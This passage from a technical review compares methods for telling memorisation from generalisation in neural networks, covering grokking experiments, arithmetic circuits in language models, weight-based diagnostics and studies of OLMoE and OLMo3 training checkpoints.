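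The test is sensitive to quite small amounts of memorisation. The grammar allows two million sentences, and the training data contained one million of them. A model that had memorised all the training sentences and gave each one equal probability would need log₂ 10⁶, or 19.93 bits, per sentence. Perfect memory can therefore improve the average score by only one bit, to −15.51.

Wang and colleagues trained three transformers for a million updates. In all three, training and held-out sentences improved together at first, towards the baseline of −14.51. The smallest model stayed close to the baseline for both. In the medium-sized model, training sentences then fell below the baseline while held-out sentences got worse. The split was larger in the largest model, where nearly every training sentence was more predictable than the held-out sentences by the end. The two larger models therefore learned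 the grammar first and memorised later, the reverse of grokking. The training data included half of all possible sentences, which probably made the grammar easy to learn, and the researchers used no weight decay to discourage memorising afterwards.

Beating the baseline is evidence of memorising, but a model can also memorise without beating it. If training sentences scored −13 and held-out sentences −11, neither would beat the baseline of −14.51, but the two-bit difference would suggest some memorisation of the training sentences. Researchers therefore need to plot both training and held-out scores. A greater limitation is that calculating the baseline requires knowing exactly how the data was generated. For ordinary English or computer code, nobody knows how predictable a text would be to a reader who had learned every general pattern and memorised nothing.

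### Comparing models at the same level of memorisation

Researchers can still use realistic tasks to compare how far different kinds of training carry over to new problems. But more training tends to raise scores on both the training problems and new ones, so a method may seem to generalise better only because its model trained for longer. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore chose checkpoints at which the models did equally well on the training problems, then compared their scores on other problems.

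Researchers used 64 programming-contest problems to compare three ways of teaching Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. One version learned to imitate reference solutions in Python. Another was trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own programs and is rewarded for those that pass the tests. A third received no training, only a solved example in its prompt. The researchers then tested each version on the original problems in Python, followed by increasingly distant ones: the same problems in C++, the same underlying tasks with new stories, different problems that used the same type of algorithm, and different problems with no deliberately related algorithm.

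This table gives the percentage of attempts that passed all the tests:

| Version | Original, Python | Original, C++ | New story | Same algorithm type | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26 | 24 | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| Imitation, matched near 60 | 61 | 41 | 31 | 19 | 22 |
| Reinforcement learning, matched near 60 | 60 | 54 | 38 | 33 | 35 |
| Imitation, matched near 70 | 69 | 44 | 29 | 18 | 20 |
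| Reinforcement learning, matched near 70 | 71 | 63 | 43 | 32 | 34 |
| Solved version of the original in the prompt | 65 | 57 | 63 | 17 | 10 |

The imitation results clearly show learning that depended on familiar wording. At the later checkpoint, imitation had raised the score on the original problems by 43 points, but when the same tasks were given a new story, the score fell back to 29%, its level before training. The model had learned to choose suitable algorithms for the original problems, but often chose the wrong kind once the story changed. Its C++ also failed to compile 17.6% of the time, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning. Evaluators similarly alter known security challenges to test whether a model can solve them without the details it may remember.

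The model kept more of its ability to solve distant problems when it was fine-tuned on its own correct programs rather than on solutions from elsewhere, and only 6.8% of its C++ programs then failed to compile. Adding the key idea to each problem as a hint during reinforcement learning sped up progress on the training problems, where the model reached about 60% after 60 steps instead of 170, but the resulting model did worse on the most distant problems.

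"Matched memorisation" compares models with equal scores on the original problems. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues call this score exact recall, but a model can also pass a training problem by solving it, so how much of the score comes from memory is unknown. The untrained model already passed 26% of these problems, and reinforcement learning also improved the model's performance on unrelated problems. At equal scores, the model trained with reinforcement learning may therefore have memorised less than the imitation model.

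The advantage on distant problems is also uncertain. With only 64 problems at each level, a difference of a few points means little. When the researchers trained on 256 problems instead, all the methods scored about the same on the two most distant levels, though reinforcement learning still led on the C++ versions and, by a smaller margin, on the new stories.

### Learning a rule together with its exceptions

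Most of these tests check whether an answer came from a rule or from memory, but many real tasks need both. Most English past tenses follow a rule, for example, but a speaker has to memorise exceptions such as "went". In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (*Physical Review X*, November 2026), Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová worked out mathematically when a model can both learn a rule and memorise exceptions.

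In their model, each input **x** is a list of random numbers and each label is +1 or −1. For most training examples a fixed rule determines the label:

*y* = sign(**w**\* · **x**)

Here **w**\* is a hidden list of weights. The remaining fraction ε of the examples are "facts", whose labels come from a coin toss. The data doesn't mark which examples are facts. The learner should reproduce the facts' labels and also apply the rule to new inputs.

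A simple linear learner, which bases its answer on a weighted sum of the inputs, cannot both learn the rule and memorise the facts well. With exactly the right weights for the rule, it would get half of the facts wrong, and changing the weights to fit the facts makes it apply the rule less accurately. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights similar to weight decay, shifts the balance between the two kinds of error, but no setting makes both low.

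Spare capacity removes much of this conflict. Farné and colleagues analysed learners with a huge number of fixed features, which resemble the lazy networks described earlier. Two numbers determine how such a learner divides its capacity. One, μ₁, is the strength of the linear part of the features, which can express the rule. The other, μ⋆, is the strength of the nonlinear part, which can store individual examples. If training minimises the squared error, the learner recalls every fact and also applies the rule as well as this kind of learner can when

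μ₁/μ⋆ = 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

The ratio is about 1.03 for ε = 0.1 and about 0.44 for ε = 0.5, so a learner with more facts to store needs relatively more of the nonlinear part. With ε = 0.1 and two rule-following examples for each number in the input, the learner recalls all the facts and misclassifies 20.8% of new inputs. The best possible method for learning the rule, which does not have to store any facts, misclassifies 20.1%.

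Memorising everything therefore adds very little error here, but the learner's error grows relative to the best possible error as the data increases. Four times as much data eventually halves the learner's error and cuts the best possible error to a quarter. Farné and colleagues leave open whether a neural network that learns its own features could match the faster rate while remembering the facts. Saravanan's *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers* takes up a version of this question. It proves that, in its setting, the amount by which memorisation worsens rule learning equals a measure of how well a transformer can localise the facts. This result concerns what a network can represent, and training may not find such a solution.

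An experiment with photographs suggests that learned features help. Farné and colleagues labelled cats +1 and dogs −1, and gave 1,228 pictures of cars random labels. They trained networks on the whole set, froze the features, and refitted only the final layer with different amounts of regularisation. With random, untrained features, the network failed to reproduce a substantial share of the car labels at the setting that worked best for new cats and dogs. A trained two-layer network classified new cats and dogs more accurately and reproduced more of the car labels. A trained four-layer network reproduced every car label at its best setting for cats and dogs.

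The cars may have made this easier, because they look nothing like the animals and a network could handle them separately. Storing an exception is harder when it contradicts the rule for very similar cases. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* introduces a task of this kind, based on transitive inference. The learner has to learn that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C, and also memorise an exception to that pattern.

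Summerfield and colleagues (2026) found in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* that people and networks both tend to settle on rules that are too simple for the data, and that teaching simple rules before exceptions helps them get past these rules. A plateau in a training curve could reflect a rule that works for most cases, and the next jump could come from learning the exceptions.

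Liu and Lu's experiments show how thoroughly exceptions can hide a rule. They trained two-layer networks to add on the 113-hour clock, using half of the possible sums, and replaced up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones. Even at 80%, the right answer was still 28 times as common as any other, appearing 20% of the time while each of the 112 wrong answers appeared about 0.7% of the time.

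Large networks memorised the wrong answers, and at 80% noise they also did badly on held-out sums. A developer looking at held-out accuracy would have concluded that they had not learned to add. Liu and Lu then deleted all but the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. The reduced networks got almost every held-out sum right, while the deleted parts accounted for most of the memorised errors. A more general method, which didn't use frequencies, classified whole neurons as storing either the rule or memorised answers. It recovered less of the ability because the rule was spread over many neurons that also stored wrong answers.

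## Evidence from inside the network

Liu and Lu could isolate the rule in their networks because they already knew what an addition circuit looks like. In a language model, researchers first have to find the circuit. They can study the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Some methods try to work out how the network gets its answers. Others reduce the weights or outputs to a single number that tends to change when generalisation does, which takes less work but reveals less about the cause.

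### Shortcuts or an algorithm for addition

Small sums are a good case for looking inside a model because, as Dalton's search showed, correct answers to them prove little. Two groups of researchers have examined how language models add, and they describe their findings in very different terms.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than one general algorithm or a table of answers. They studied GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, along with Pythia-6.9B and two of Meta's Llama 3 models. They used activation patching to find which parts of each model mattered for arithmetic. For example, they ran a model on 226 − 68 but replaced one part's activations with those from 21 + 17, then measured how much less likely the model became to answer 158 and how much more likely to answer 38.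 In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of its performance on the four basic operations.

In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the right answers. Most of them responded to simple patterns. One neuron was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to features of a single input, such as whether the first number was even. Neurons like these can single out the answer together, even if none does so alone. If one raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those from 155 to 165, and a third those ending in 8, only 158 is raised by all three.

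A program matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern. When the researchers silenced all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on questions that fitted it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other questions generally fell less. The model still got many of the affected questions right because several patterns support each answer. The questions it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker.

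Nikankin and colleagues also examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 updates, from update 23,000 to the end of training at 143,000. The final set of neurons came together gradually. On average, the neurons that would keep their roles until the end accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution at each checkpoint. Silencing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. They conclude that the mechanism emerged steadily and did not replace an earlier one. But they started at update 23,000 because it was the first checkpoint where the model did arithmetic well, so the model could have improved suddenly, or used a different method, before then.

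Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number *a* roughly as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles:

helix(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …], with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

*C* is a matrix that converts these nine values into the model's activations. Each *T* is the number of steps around one circle. For 36 + 59, the ten-step circle gives the last digit, since 6 + 9 is 15, which wraps around to 5. The hundred-step circle gives 95, and the straight line distinguishes 95 from 195.

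Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating these circles, much as Nanda and colleagues' small networks did. In GPT-J, attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, brings the two numbers together at the end of the question. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

To test whether GPT-J used the helix, the researchers took a question with the wrong first number and patched in activations for the right one. The model's real activations raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Activations rebuilt from the nine helix values raised it by 7.21, while those rebuilt from a nine-term polynomial raised it by only 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of the information that GPT-J uses to add. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines two helices into a third. They suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities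 as the modular addition networks, but have not shown it.

Both accounts can be largely true, because one describes how models represent numbers and the other describes how individual neurons respond to them. A neuron that reads the ten-step circle will respond to every sum with a particular last digit, so it is also a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' sense. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that important neurons in GPT-J responded in such repeating patterns, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that wave-like features are part of the mechanism.

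Researchers still dispute whether a single procedure produces the sum. The evidence for one is incomplete, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that rotation may be only one of several methods a model uses. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B, which got 98% of the sums right, than in the other two models, which got about 80%. On three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix also worked less well than a general-purpose summary of the activations. Overlapping shortcuts are therefore the safer description of these models' arithmetic overall, though rotation is a plausible explanation for part of their addition.

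Both studies found parts of the models that many different questions share, which a table of separate answers would not need, but neither tested sums known to be absent from the training data. Both also used numbers that the models read as single tokens, so their results are little evidence of how a model carries from one digit to the next in longer sums.

### Preventing a structure from forming

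Silencing part of a finished model shows that the model now depends on it, but not that the model had to develop it to gain the ability. The part might be a leftover from early training that has become entangled with the rest of the model. Chen, Schwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* by intervening during training.

Chen and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of its attention heads, the components that link words to one another, come to specialise in grammatical relationships. When "nests" is hidden in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may link it to "ugly" and another to "builds". Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it by checking how often a word's strongest link led to the word it grammatically depends on, using the best head for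 each type of relationship.

In three runs with different random starting weights, the structure appeared abruptly while the loss was falling steeply. Soon afterwards, accuracy jumped on BLiMP, a test of whether the model prefers the grammatical sentence in each pair. These jumps remained when the researchers used continuous scores, so all-or-nothing marking did not create them. The order of events suggests that the ability depended on the structure. However, among models trained from different random starts, those with more of the structure were not better at grammar.

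To test the connection, they added a term to the training loss:

*L* = *L*(hidden words) + λ Σ γ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here γ is the strongest attention in each direction between two grammatically linked words, added together. A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative λ rewards it. These are the averages over three runs after 100,000 updates:

| Training | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
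|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Structure rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Structure penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Structure penalised for the first 3,000 updates | 1.75 | 75% |

With the penalty in place throughout, grammatical ability did not jump. This is much stronger evidence than the order of events alone. Still, the model's 67% accuracy is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so it learned a good deal of grammar in some other way. The penalty also discourages the model from looking at words it may need for other reasons, and this could explain some of the lost accuracy. Rewarding the structure produced more of it but did not improve grammar, and it made the loss much worse.

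The penalised model's loss also dropped, but earlier, at about 6,000 updates. Chen and colleagues think it was learning a competing strategy that draws on the surrounding words more diffusely. Penalising the structure for only 3,000 updates slightly improved the model, perhaps because it learned some of this strategy first, but the advantage faded with longer training. When the penalty lasted well beyond 6,000 updates, the abrupt rise in the structure never happened. Models did worst when the researchers removed the penalty in the middle of the early drop.

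This method can show that a jump depends on a particular structure, but it does not identify the algorithm the structure serves or show how much of the model's grammar consists of rules rather than remembered phrases. Researchers must also know which structure to suppress and then retrain the model, which would be very expensive for a large model.

### How tightly the loss constrains the weights

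Researchers can also measure how complex each part of a network is, since a large store of memorised phrases should take more information to specify than a simple rule. The local learning coefficient measures this complexity by how tightly the loss constrains the weights. It is low when the weights can change in many directions with almost no effect on the loss.

Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the current loss. The coefficient is

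λ = −log₂[*V*(ε/2)/*V*(ε)] as ε approaches zero.

Suppose a network has ten weights. The loss rises with the square of any change to four of them, and changing the other six doesn't affect it. Halving ε shrinks the permitted range of each of the four by a factor of √2, so each adds ½ to the coefficient. The other six add nothing, so the total is 2.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, refined this measure in two ways. They varied only the weights of one part, such as a single attention head, and they measured the loss on particular kinds of text. Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a language model, so they estimated the coefficient by repeatedly nudging the weights at random while pulling them back towards low loss and their original values. The estimate is

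*nβ* × (average loss after nudging − original loss).

The researchers choose the factor *nβ*. If it is 30 and nudging raises the loss by 0.1 on average, the estimate is 3.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues applied the method to a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each, trained on ordinary text and code. In the second layer, the heads with the highest coefficients mostly predicted common phrases, and those that had memorised more phrases tended to have higher coefficients. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next, had lower coefficients. Their procedure is general, like the copying in Todd and colleagues' network. Heads that match opening and closing brackets also had low coefficients. In the 2025 version of their paper, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues arrange the heads on a scale from memorisation to more algorithmic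 or abstract behaviour.

When the researchers grouped the heads only by the shape of their coefficient curves during training, the groups matched what the heads did. Some heads changed roles as training went on. After 8,500 updates, one head in the first layer was helping to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By 50,000 updates, those words were no longer among the predictions that depended on it most, and it was helping to match brackets.

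The two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on general text, but one had a higher coefficient on computer code, which gave the researchers a hypothesis to test. When they disabled that head, the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

The estimates assume that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues therefore trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values. A more basic difficulty is that the coefficient measures complexity, which is different from memorisation. A head that has learned a complicated rule could have a higher coefficient than one that stores only a few phrases. The coefficient correlates with how much a head has memorised, but the researchers identified what each head does by disabling it and inspecting the predictions that got worse.

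### Losing the ability to generalise

Grokking experiments usually end soon after held-out accuracy rises. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) kept training and found that networks can lose the ability to generalise. They call this late phase anti-grokking. In a transformer trained on modular addition, held-out accuracy averaged 97% after grokking and 68% in the late phase, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. A network trained to recognise handwritten digits from 1,000 images ended with a held-out accuracy of 50%. Held-out accuracy also fell in a larger transformer that had learned to combine pairs of facts.

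Training and held-out accuracy look much the same in this phase as they do before grokking. Prakash and Martin looked for a difference in the weights, using a method that needs no data:

1. Take the matrix of weights from one layer and shuffle its entries at random.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues of **W**ᵀ**W**/*N*, where **W** is the shuffled matrix and *N* its longer side. They show how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions.
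3. Compare them with the range expected for a matrix of independent random numbers.
4. Count the eigenvalues that lie clearly above that range. These are the "correlation traps".

For a matrix with *N* rows, *M* columns and entries of variance σ², the top of the expected range is

σ²(1 + √(*M*/*N*))².

The first layer of the digit network has 784 × 200 weights. If they are rescaled to a variance of 1, the limit is about 2.27.

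Prakash and Martin found no traps in the addition network before or during its period of good generalisation. In the late phase, each of its eight matrices had between three and seven. The average count in the digit network's first layer rose from zero to 7.5, but only to 2 with weight decay, when held-out accuracy also fell less. Small counts call for caution because an earlier paper on the effect, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), lists one trap in each of two layers when the digit network was at its best, where the later paper lists none.

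Networks have no traps before grokking, when they still rely on memorised answers, so finding no traps doesn't show that a network has learned a rule. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) links certain traps to overfitting on particular training examples, but that finding concerns the late phase.

The cause of the traps is only partly clear. Shuffling keeps the weights' values but discards their positions, so the cause must lie in the values. At one late checkpoint of the digit network, Prakash and Martin counted an average of 38.2 traps over repeated shuffles. Subtracting the average weight from each layer hardly changed this number, but setting the largest weights to zero, one for each trap, reduced it to 22.8. They emphasise that many traps remained, but the 40% drop suggests that unusually large weights account for a good part of the effect.

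Some traps are harmless or even useful. To find those that matter, the researchers removed one trap at a time, reversed the shuffle to recover a working network, and measured how much its outputs changed on random inputs. Traps with larger effects on the outputs tended to have larger effects on held-out error, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. In another experiment, they continued training the digit network while removing its traps, which raised held-out accuracy from 50.3% to 64.5%. Ordinary training left it at 50.8%, so traps seem to contribute to the problem. However, a cruder edit, removing the largest weights instead, raised accuracy to 58.9%, more than half the gain from removing traps.

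Prakash and Martin also found traps, sometimes many, in two language models released by OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They did not test whether the traps affect performance. For now, traps correlate with one kind of lost generalisation in small networks and do not show which algorithm a network uses.

### Locating grokking before it is complete

Other measures may give some warning that a network is about to generalise. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that in all 12 grokking runs, which covered four operations, the two strongest components of an attention matrix became nearly equal in strength before held-out accuracy rose. But because these runs all grokked, they don't show how often the same signal would appear without generalisation following.

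Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, did measure false alarms. They followed a small transformer's confidence on 100 fixed training examples of modular addition. At each update they recorded the log-probability of every correct answer and summarised the 100 values by 19 percentiles. They then divided training into windows and fitted a linear rule to the way the percentiles changed within each one. Their signal is the residual, the relative error that remains when this rule reconstructs the changes:

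residual = √(Σ‖actual − reconstructed‖²) / √(Σ‖actual‖²)

A high residual means that the network's pattern of confidence is changing in a way that a simple linear rule cannot follow. The researchers tested it on 17 new runs, five of which grokked. A run that grokked ranked above one that did not about 93% of the time. Turning the residual into an alarm was harder:

| Alarm threshold, relative to the run's baseline | Grokking runs flagged | Other runs flagged |
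|---|---|---|
| 5 times, in any window | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 |
| 10 times, in two consecutive windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 |
| 20 times, in any window | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 |

With the middle rule, correct alarms came a median of 1,068 updates before grokking (95% interval 142 to 2,426), but six of the ten alarms were false. The researchers dated grokking from when held-out accuracy passed 99%, so an alarm could count as early even if accuracy was already climbing. On runs with another set of random starts, the same rule missed every case of grokking.

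The size of the weights was sometimes a better guide than the residual. When the researchers compared each run's highest values, total weight norm was higher in grokking runs than in the others 98% of the time, while the residual was higher 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. The residual was more useful for finding sensitive periods within a run. Random changes to the weights disturbed the network about three times as much when the residual was high as when it was low. But halving the learning rate in response to the residual did not reliably speed up grokking, and one of the ten runs failed.

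Wang, Ying and Kanamori suggest using the residual to choose which part of training to examine more closely. They do not present it as a universal predictor of grokking or as a rule for when to intervene. It gave shorter warnings on modular multiplication and failed in some variations of the addition task. It correlates with the transition but does not describe what the network is learning. Where researchers already know the circuit, they could then use restricted loss to check whether it is forming in that part of training.

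## What the checkpoints of large language models show

Grokking in small networks depends on repeated examples, but a large language model trains on most of its text about once, so it never has a fixed set of examples to master before it learns to generalise. Researchers need checkpoints to look for similar delays, and only some developers publish them. Studies of these checkpoints have found delayed gains that resemble grokking, as well as abilities that vanish and return within less than 1% of a training run.

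### Delayed gains in OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with seven billion parameters. They used ten evenly spaced checkpoints and took 10,000 passages of training data from each of four domains: mathematics, code, commonsense and organic chemistry. Let ℓ(*t*) be the average loss per token on a passage after *t* updates, and let *T* be the end of training. They counted a passage as memorised from the point after which every checkpoint satisfied

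ℓ(*t*) ≤ ε and |ℓ(*t*) − ℓ(*T*)| ≤ δ.

The loss had to be low and already close to its final value. They set δ to 0.05 and chose ε separately for each domain so that 20 to 25% of the passages qualified before the last checkpoint.

Li and colleagues measured generalisation with benchmark questions from the same domains. The raw checkpoints were poor at following instructions, so they briefly fine-tuned each one before testing it. They also discarded the 10% of questions that an automated check rated most likely to have leaked into the training data. Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after many passages had met the definition of memorised. The number of such passages was higher for mathematics and code than for the other two domains.

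Li and colleagues then divided the data more finely, grouping the passages by the checkpoint at which each became memorised and the questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to give consistently correct answers. They used a program that compares the content of texts to match each group of passages with a group of questions. In four matched pairs from mathematics, accuracy on the questions jumped after the loss on the passages had levelled off. The delay was longer for passages whose loss took longer to level off. Li and colleagues call this local grokking because it happened at different times for different groups.

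The sorting explains some of this pattern. When researchers group questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to get them right, accuracy on each group is bound to jump at that checkpoint. Selection may also explain part of the delay. Li and colleagues concentrated on passages memorised early, to leave more checkpoints for studying what came next, so few groups of questions could have settled before those passages did. The matching shows only that the passages and questions had similar content, not that learning the passages helped with the questions.

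A larger problem is that a model can have a low loss on a passage it hasn't memorised. To check whether their choice of ε mattered, Li and colleagues tried values from 1.5 to 2.0 on the chemistry passages. A loss of 2.0 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.5 means about 22%. A model could easily reach those levels on text it had never seen.

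OLMoE had probably not yet seen many of these passages when they were first counted as memorised. One group qualified at about 125,000 updates, roughly a tenth of the way through training. If the data came in random order and the model saw each passage once, it had yet to see about nine-tenths of the training text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can settle on passages the model has not yet reached, and suggest that the model combines what it has learned from other text. A model cannot memorise a passage before reading it, so a low loss on such a passage is evidence of generalisation.

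Benchmark scores kept improving after the loss on many related passages had stopped falling. The delay may arise because predicting mathematical text and solving mathematical problems are different general skills, and the second is harder.

### Phrases the model has and has not seen

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues criticise Li and colleagues for defining grokking without a held-out set. They also point out that testing fine-tuned checkpoints makes it unclear how much of a gain came from the original training. *No Second Run* (2026) reports that a checkpoint's score on the same benchmark may vary greatly depending on how researchers present the questions.

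Muckatira and colleagues trained their own small models, with up to 130 million parameters, and searched the training text for key phrases from BLiMP, the grammar test described earlier. One BLiMP item contrasts "Paula references Robert" with "Paula reference Robert". The item counted as exposed if either "Paula references" or "Paula reference" appeared in the text the model saw over 2,000 updates. In the main model, exposed items reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 updates before the others on five of the six kinds of grammar that suited the method. The delay varied with the kind of grammar and the random starting weights. Splitting the items at random into groups of the same sizes did not produce comparable delays.

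This comes closer to a test of memorisation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having seen a phrase. Phrases in ordinary text tend to contain common words, which a model would learn sooner anyway, and a random split does not control for that. The search also covered all 2,000 updates, so some phrases may have first appeared after the model had passed 80%. The delays may reflect word frequency as much as a change from remembering phrases to using a grammatical rule.

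### Routes through the experts

Since the loss had stopped changing, Li and colleagues looked for changes inside OLMoE that might track its benchmark scores. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 layers. Each layer has 64 sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only some of them. The experts that a passage uses from layer to layer make up its pathway.

One of their measures is the distance between the pathways of two passages. For each layer, they listed the experts in order of use, stopping when the list covered 70% of the routing weight. They then joined each passage's lists into one and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one passage's list into the other's. Suppose one passage uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in the first layer and 9 and 1 in the second, while another uses 3 and 1, then 9 and 4. Deleting the 5 and changing the last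 1 to a 4 makes the lists identical, so the distance is 2.

The other measure is how consistent a single passage's pathway is from one layer to the next. The router stores a list of numbers for each expert. Averaging these lists, weighted by how much the passage uses each expert, gives a vector **e**ₗ for layer *l*. For a model with *L* layers, consistency depends on

(1/(*L* − 1)) Σ cos(**e**ₗ, **e**ₗ₊₁)/*m*,

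where the cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and *m* is the largest cosine for that passage. The published formula subtracts this average from 1, which would make lower values more consistent, but the published correlations treat higher values as more consistent.

Pathways were similar at the start of training, grew apart, and then became more similar again after the loss on the passages had levelled off. The change was greatest in the early layers, while in the final layer the pathways grew further apart. Pathways for mathematics and code passages did not steadily converge, so the model was not simply routing all text the same way. Consistency also kept rising after the loss had levelled off.

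Both measures tracked benchmark accuracy much better than the loss did:

| Correlation with benchmark accuracy | Mathematics | Code | Commonsense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between pathways | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Consistency across layers | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Loss on separate validation data | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

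These correlations come from very few checkpoints, because Li and colleagues used only those after accuracy began its sustained rise. Judging by their rank correlations, this seems to have left four checkpoints for mathematics and chemistry, five for commonsense and six for code. For instance, with four checkpoints and one tied score, the highest possible rank correlation is √(4.5/5), or 0.949, which is the figure they report for mathematics.

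When accuracy rises across all the checkpoints, anything else that changes steadily during training will correlate strongly with it. The number of updates would probably work about as well as the measures do. Li and colleagues found similar correlations in a 55-million-parameter model they trained, but that test has the same weakness. A better test would check whether the measures can predict when accuracy stalls or falls.

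*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) lists ten evenly spaced OLMoE checkpoints, about 500 billion tokens apart. More were available, as *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) used 34 from the same stage of training. Closer spacing is important because a model can change a lot over 500 billion tokens.

### Abilities that come and go

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, studied two families of open models: OLMo3, whose training data Dalton searched for sums, and Apertus. They built six tests in which following a shallow pattern gives one answer and doing the actual task gives another. These examples come from five of them:

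| Material given to the model | Question | Shallow answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 sums whose answers run from 1 to 32 | 68 − 62 | 33 | 6 |
| Equations whose answer is always 83 | Find *a* if 89 = 73 + *a* | 83 | 16 |
| Film reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped | Label a favourable review | Positive | Negative |
| Claims that are obviously true or false | Is a day on Mercury longer than its year? | No | Yes |
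| None | A bat and ball cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |

On the first of these tests, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training. It scored 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. The test has 494 questions, so a few lucky or unlucky answers can't explain the change. At the middle checkpoint, the model ranked the next number in the sequence above the correct answer almost every time.

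In the sixth test, the model receives 90 or more ordinary-looking facts about a historical figure, such as the name of Hitler's dog, and then answers questions about who it is and about that person's life. From 2 trillion tokens on, the same OLMo3 model identified Hitler about 90% of the time. Its accuracy on further questions, such as the name of Hitler's doctor, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The test has only five questions per person, so one changed answer can move the score by 20 points or more, but the largest swings must have involved several questions.

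Wen and colleagues call these reversals mode-hopping. They tested several more mundane explanations:

- **Noisy testing.** Scores on ten ordinary sets of questions, including mathematical word problems, stayed stable across the same training.
- **The scoring rule.** The reversals remained when the researchers measured the difference between the probabilities of the correct and shallow answers, instead of counting correct answers.
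- **Badly formatted answers.** In every test except the one about historical figures, they compared the probabilities of set answers, so the model could not lose marks for presentation.
- **Jitter from individual updates.** One more update from a saved checkpoint barely changed the model's answers, even with a high learning rate.
- **Too little training.** The models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much data as a standard rule recommends for their size.

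They also averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints, which made the swings smaller but did not remove them. The check on individual updates is the least conclusive of these, because neighbouring checkpoints were 20 billion tokens apart and many small changes could add up between them.

OLMo3's scores on ordinary questions stayed stable, so it could probably subtract throughout, rather than forgetting how and then relearning it. At 2.19 trillion tokens, the sequence in the prompt probably had a stronger influence on its answer. Continuing a sequence is also a general procedure, so the test shows which of two general procedures the model used. A model that scores zero may still be able to subtract.

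Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited room in the model, and that the data in each stretch of training may determine which one prevails. To test this, they continued training the 32-billion-parameter model from one checkpoint on different selections of data. Data that had favoured correct answers in the original run kept the model doing the sums, and data that had favoured the pattern kept it following the pattern. With randomly chosen data, it kept switching between the two. This supports the idea that data matter, but the experiment was small and used a single test, and the researchers did not look inside the model for the competing circuits. It is still odd that different stretches of well-shuffled data should have such different effects. Perhaps the two procedures were so evenly matched that small differences in the data determined which one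 the model used.

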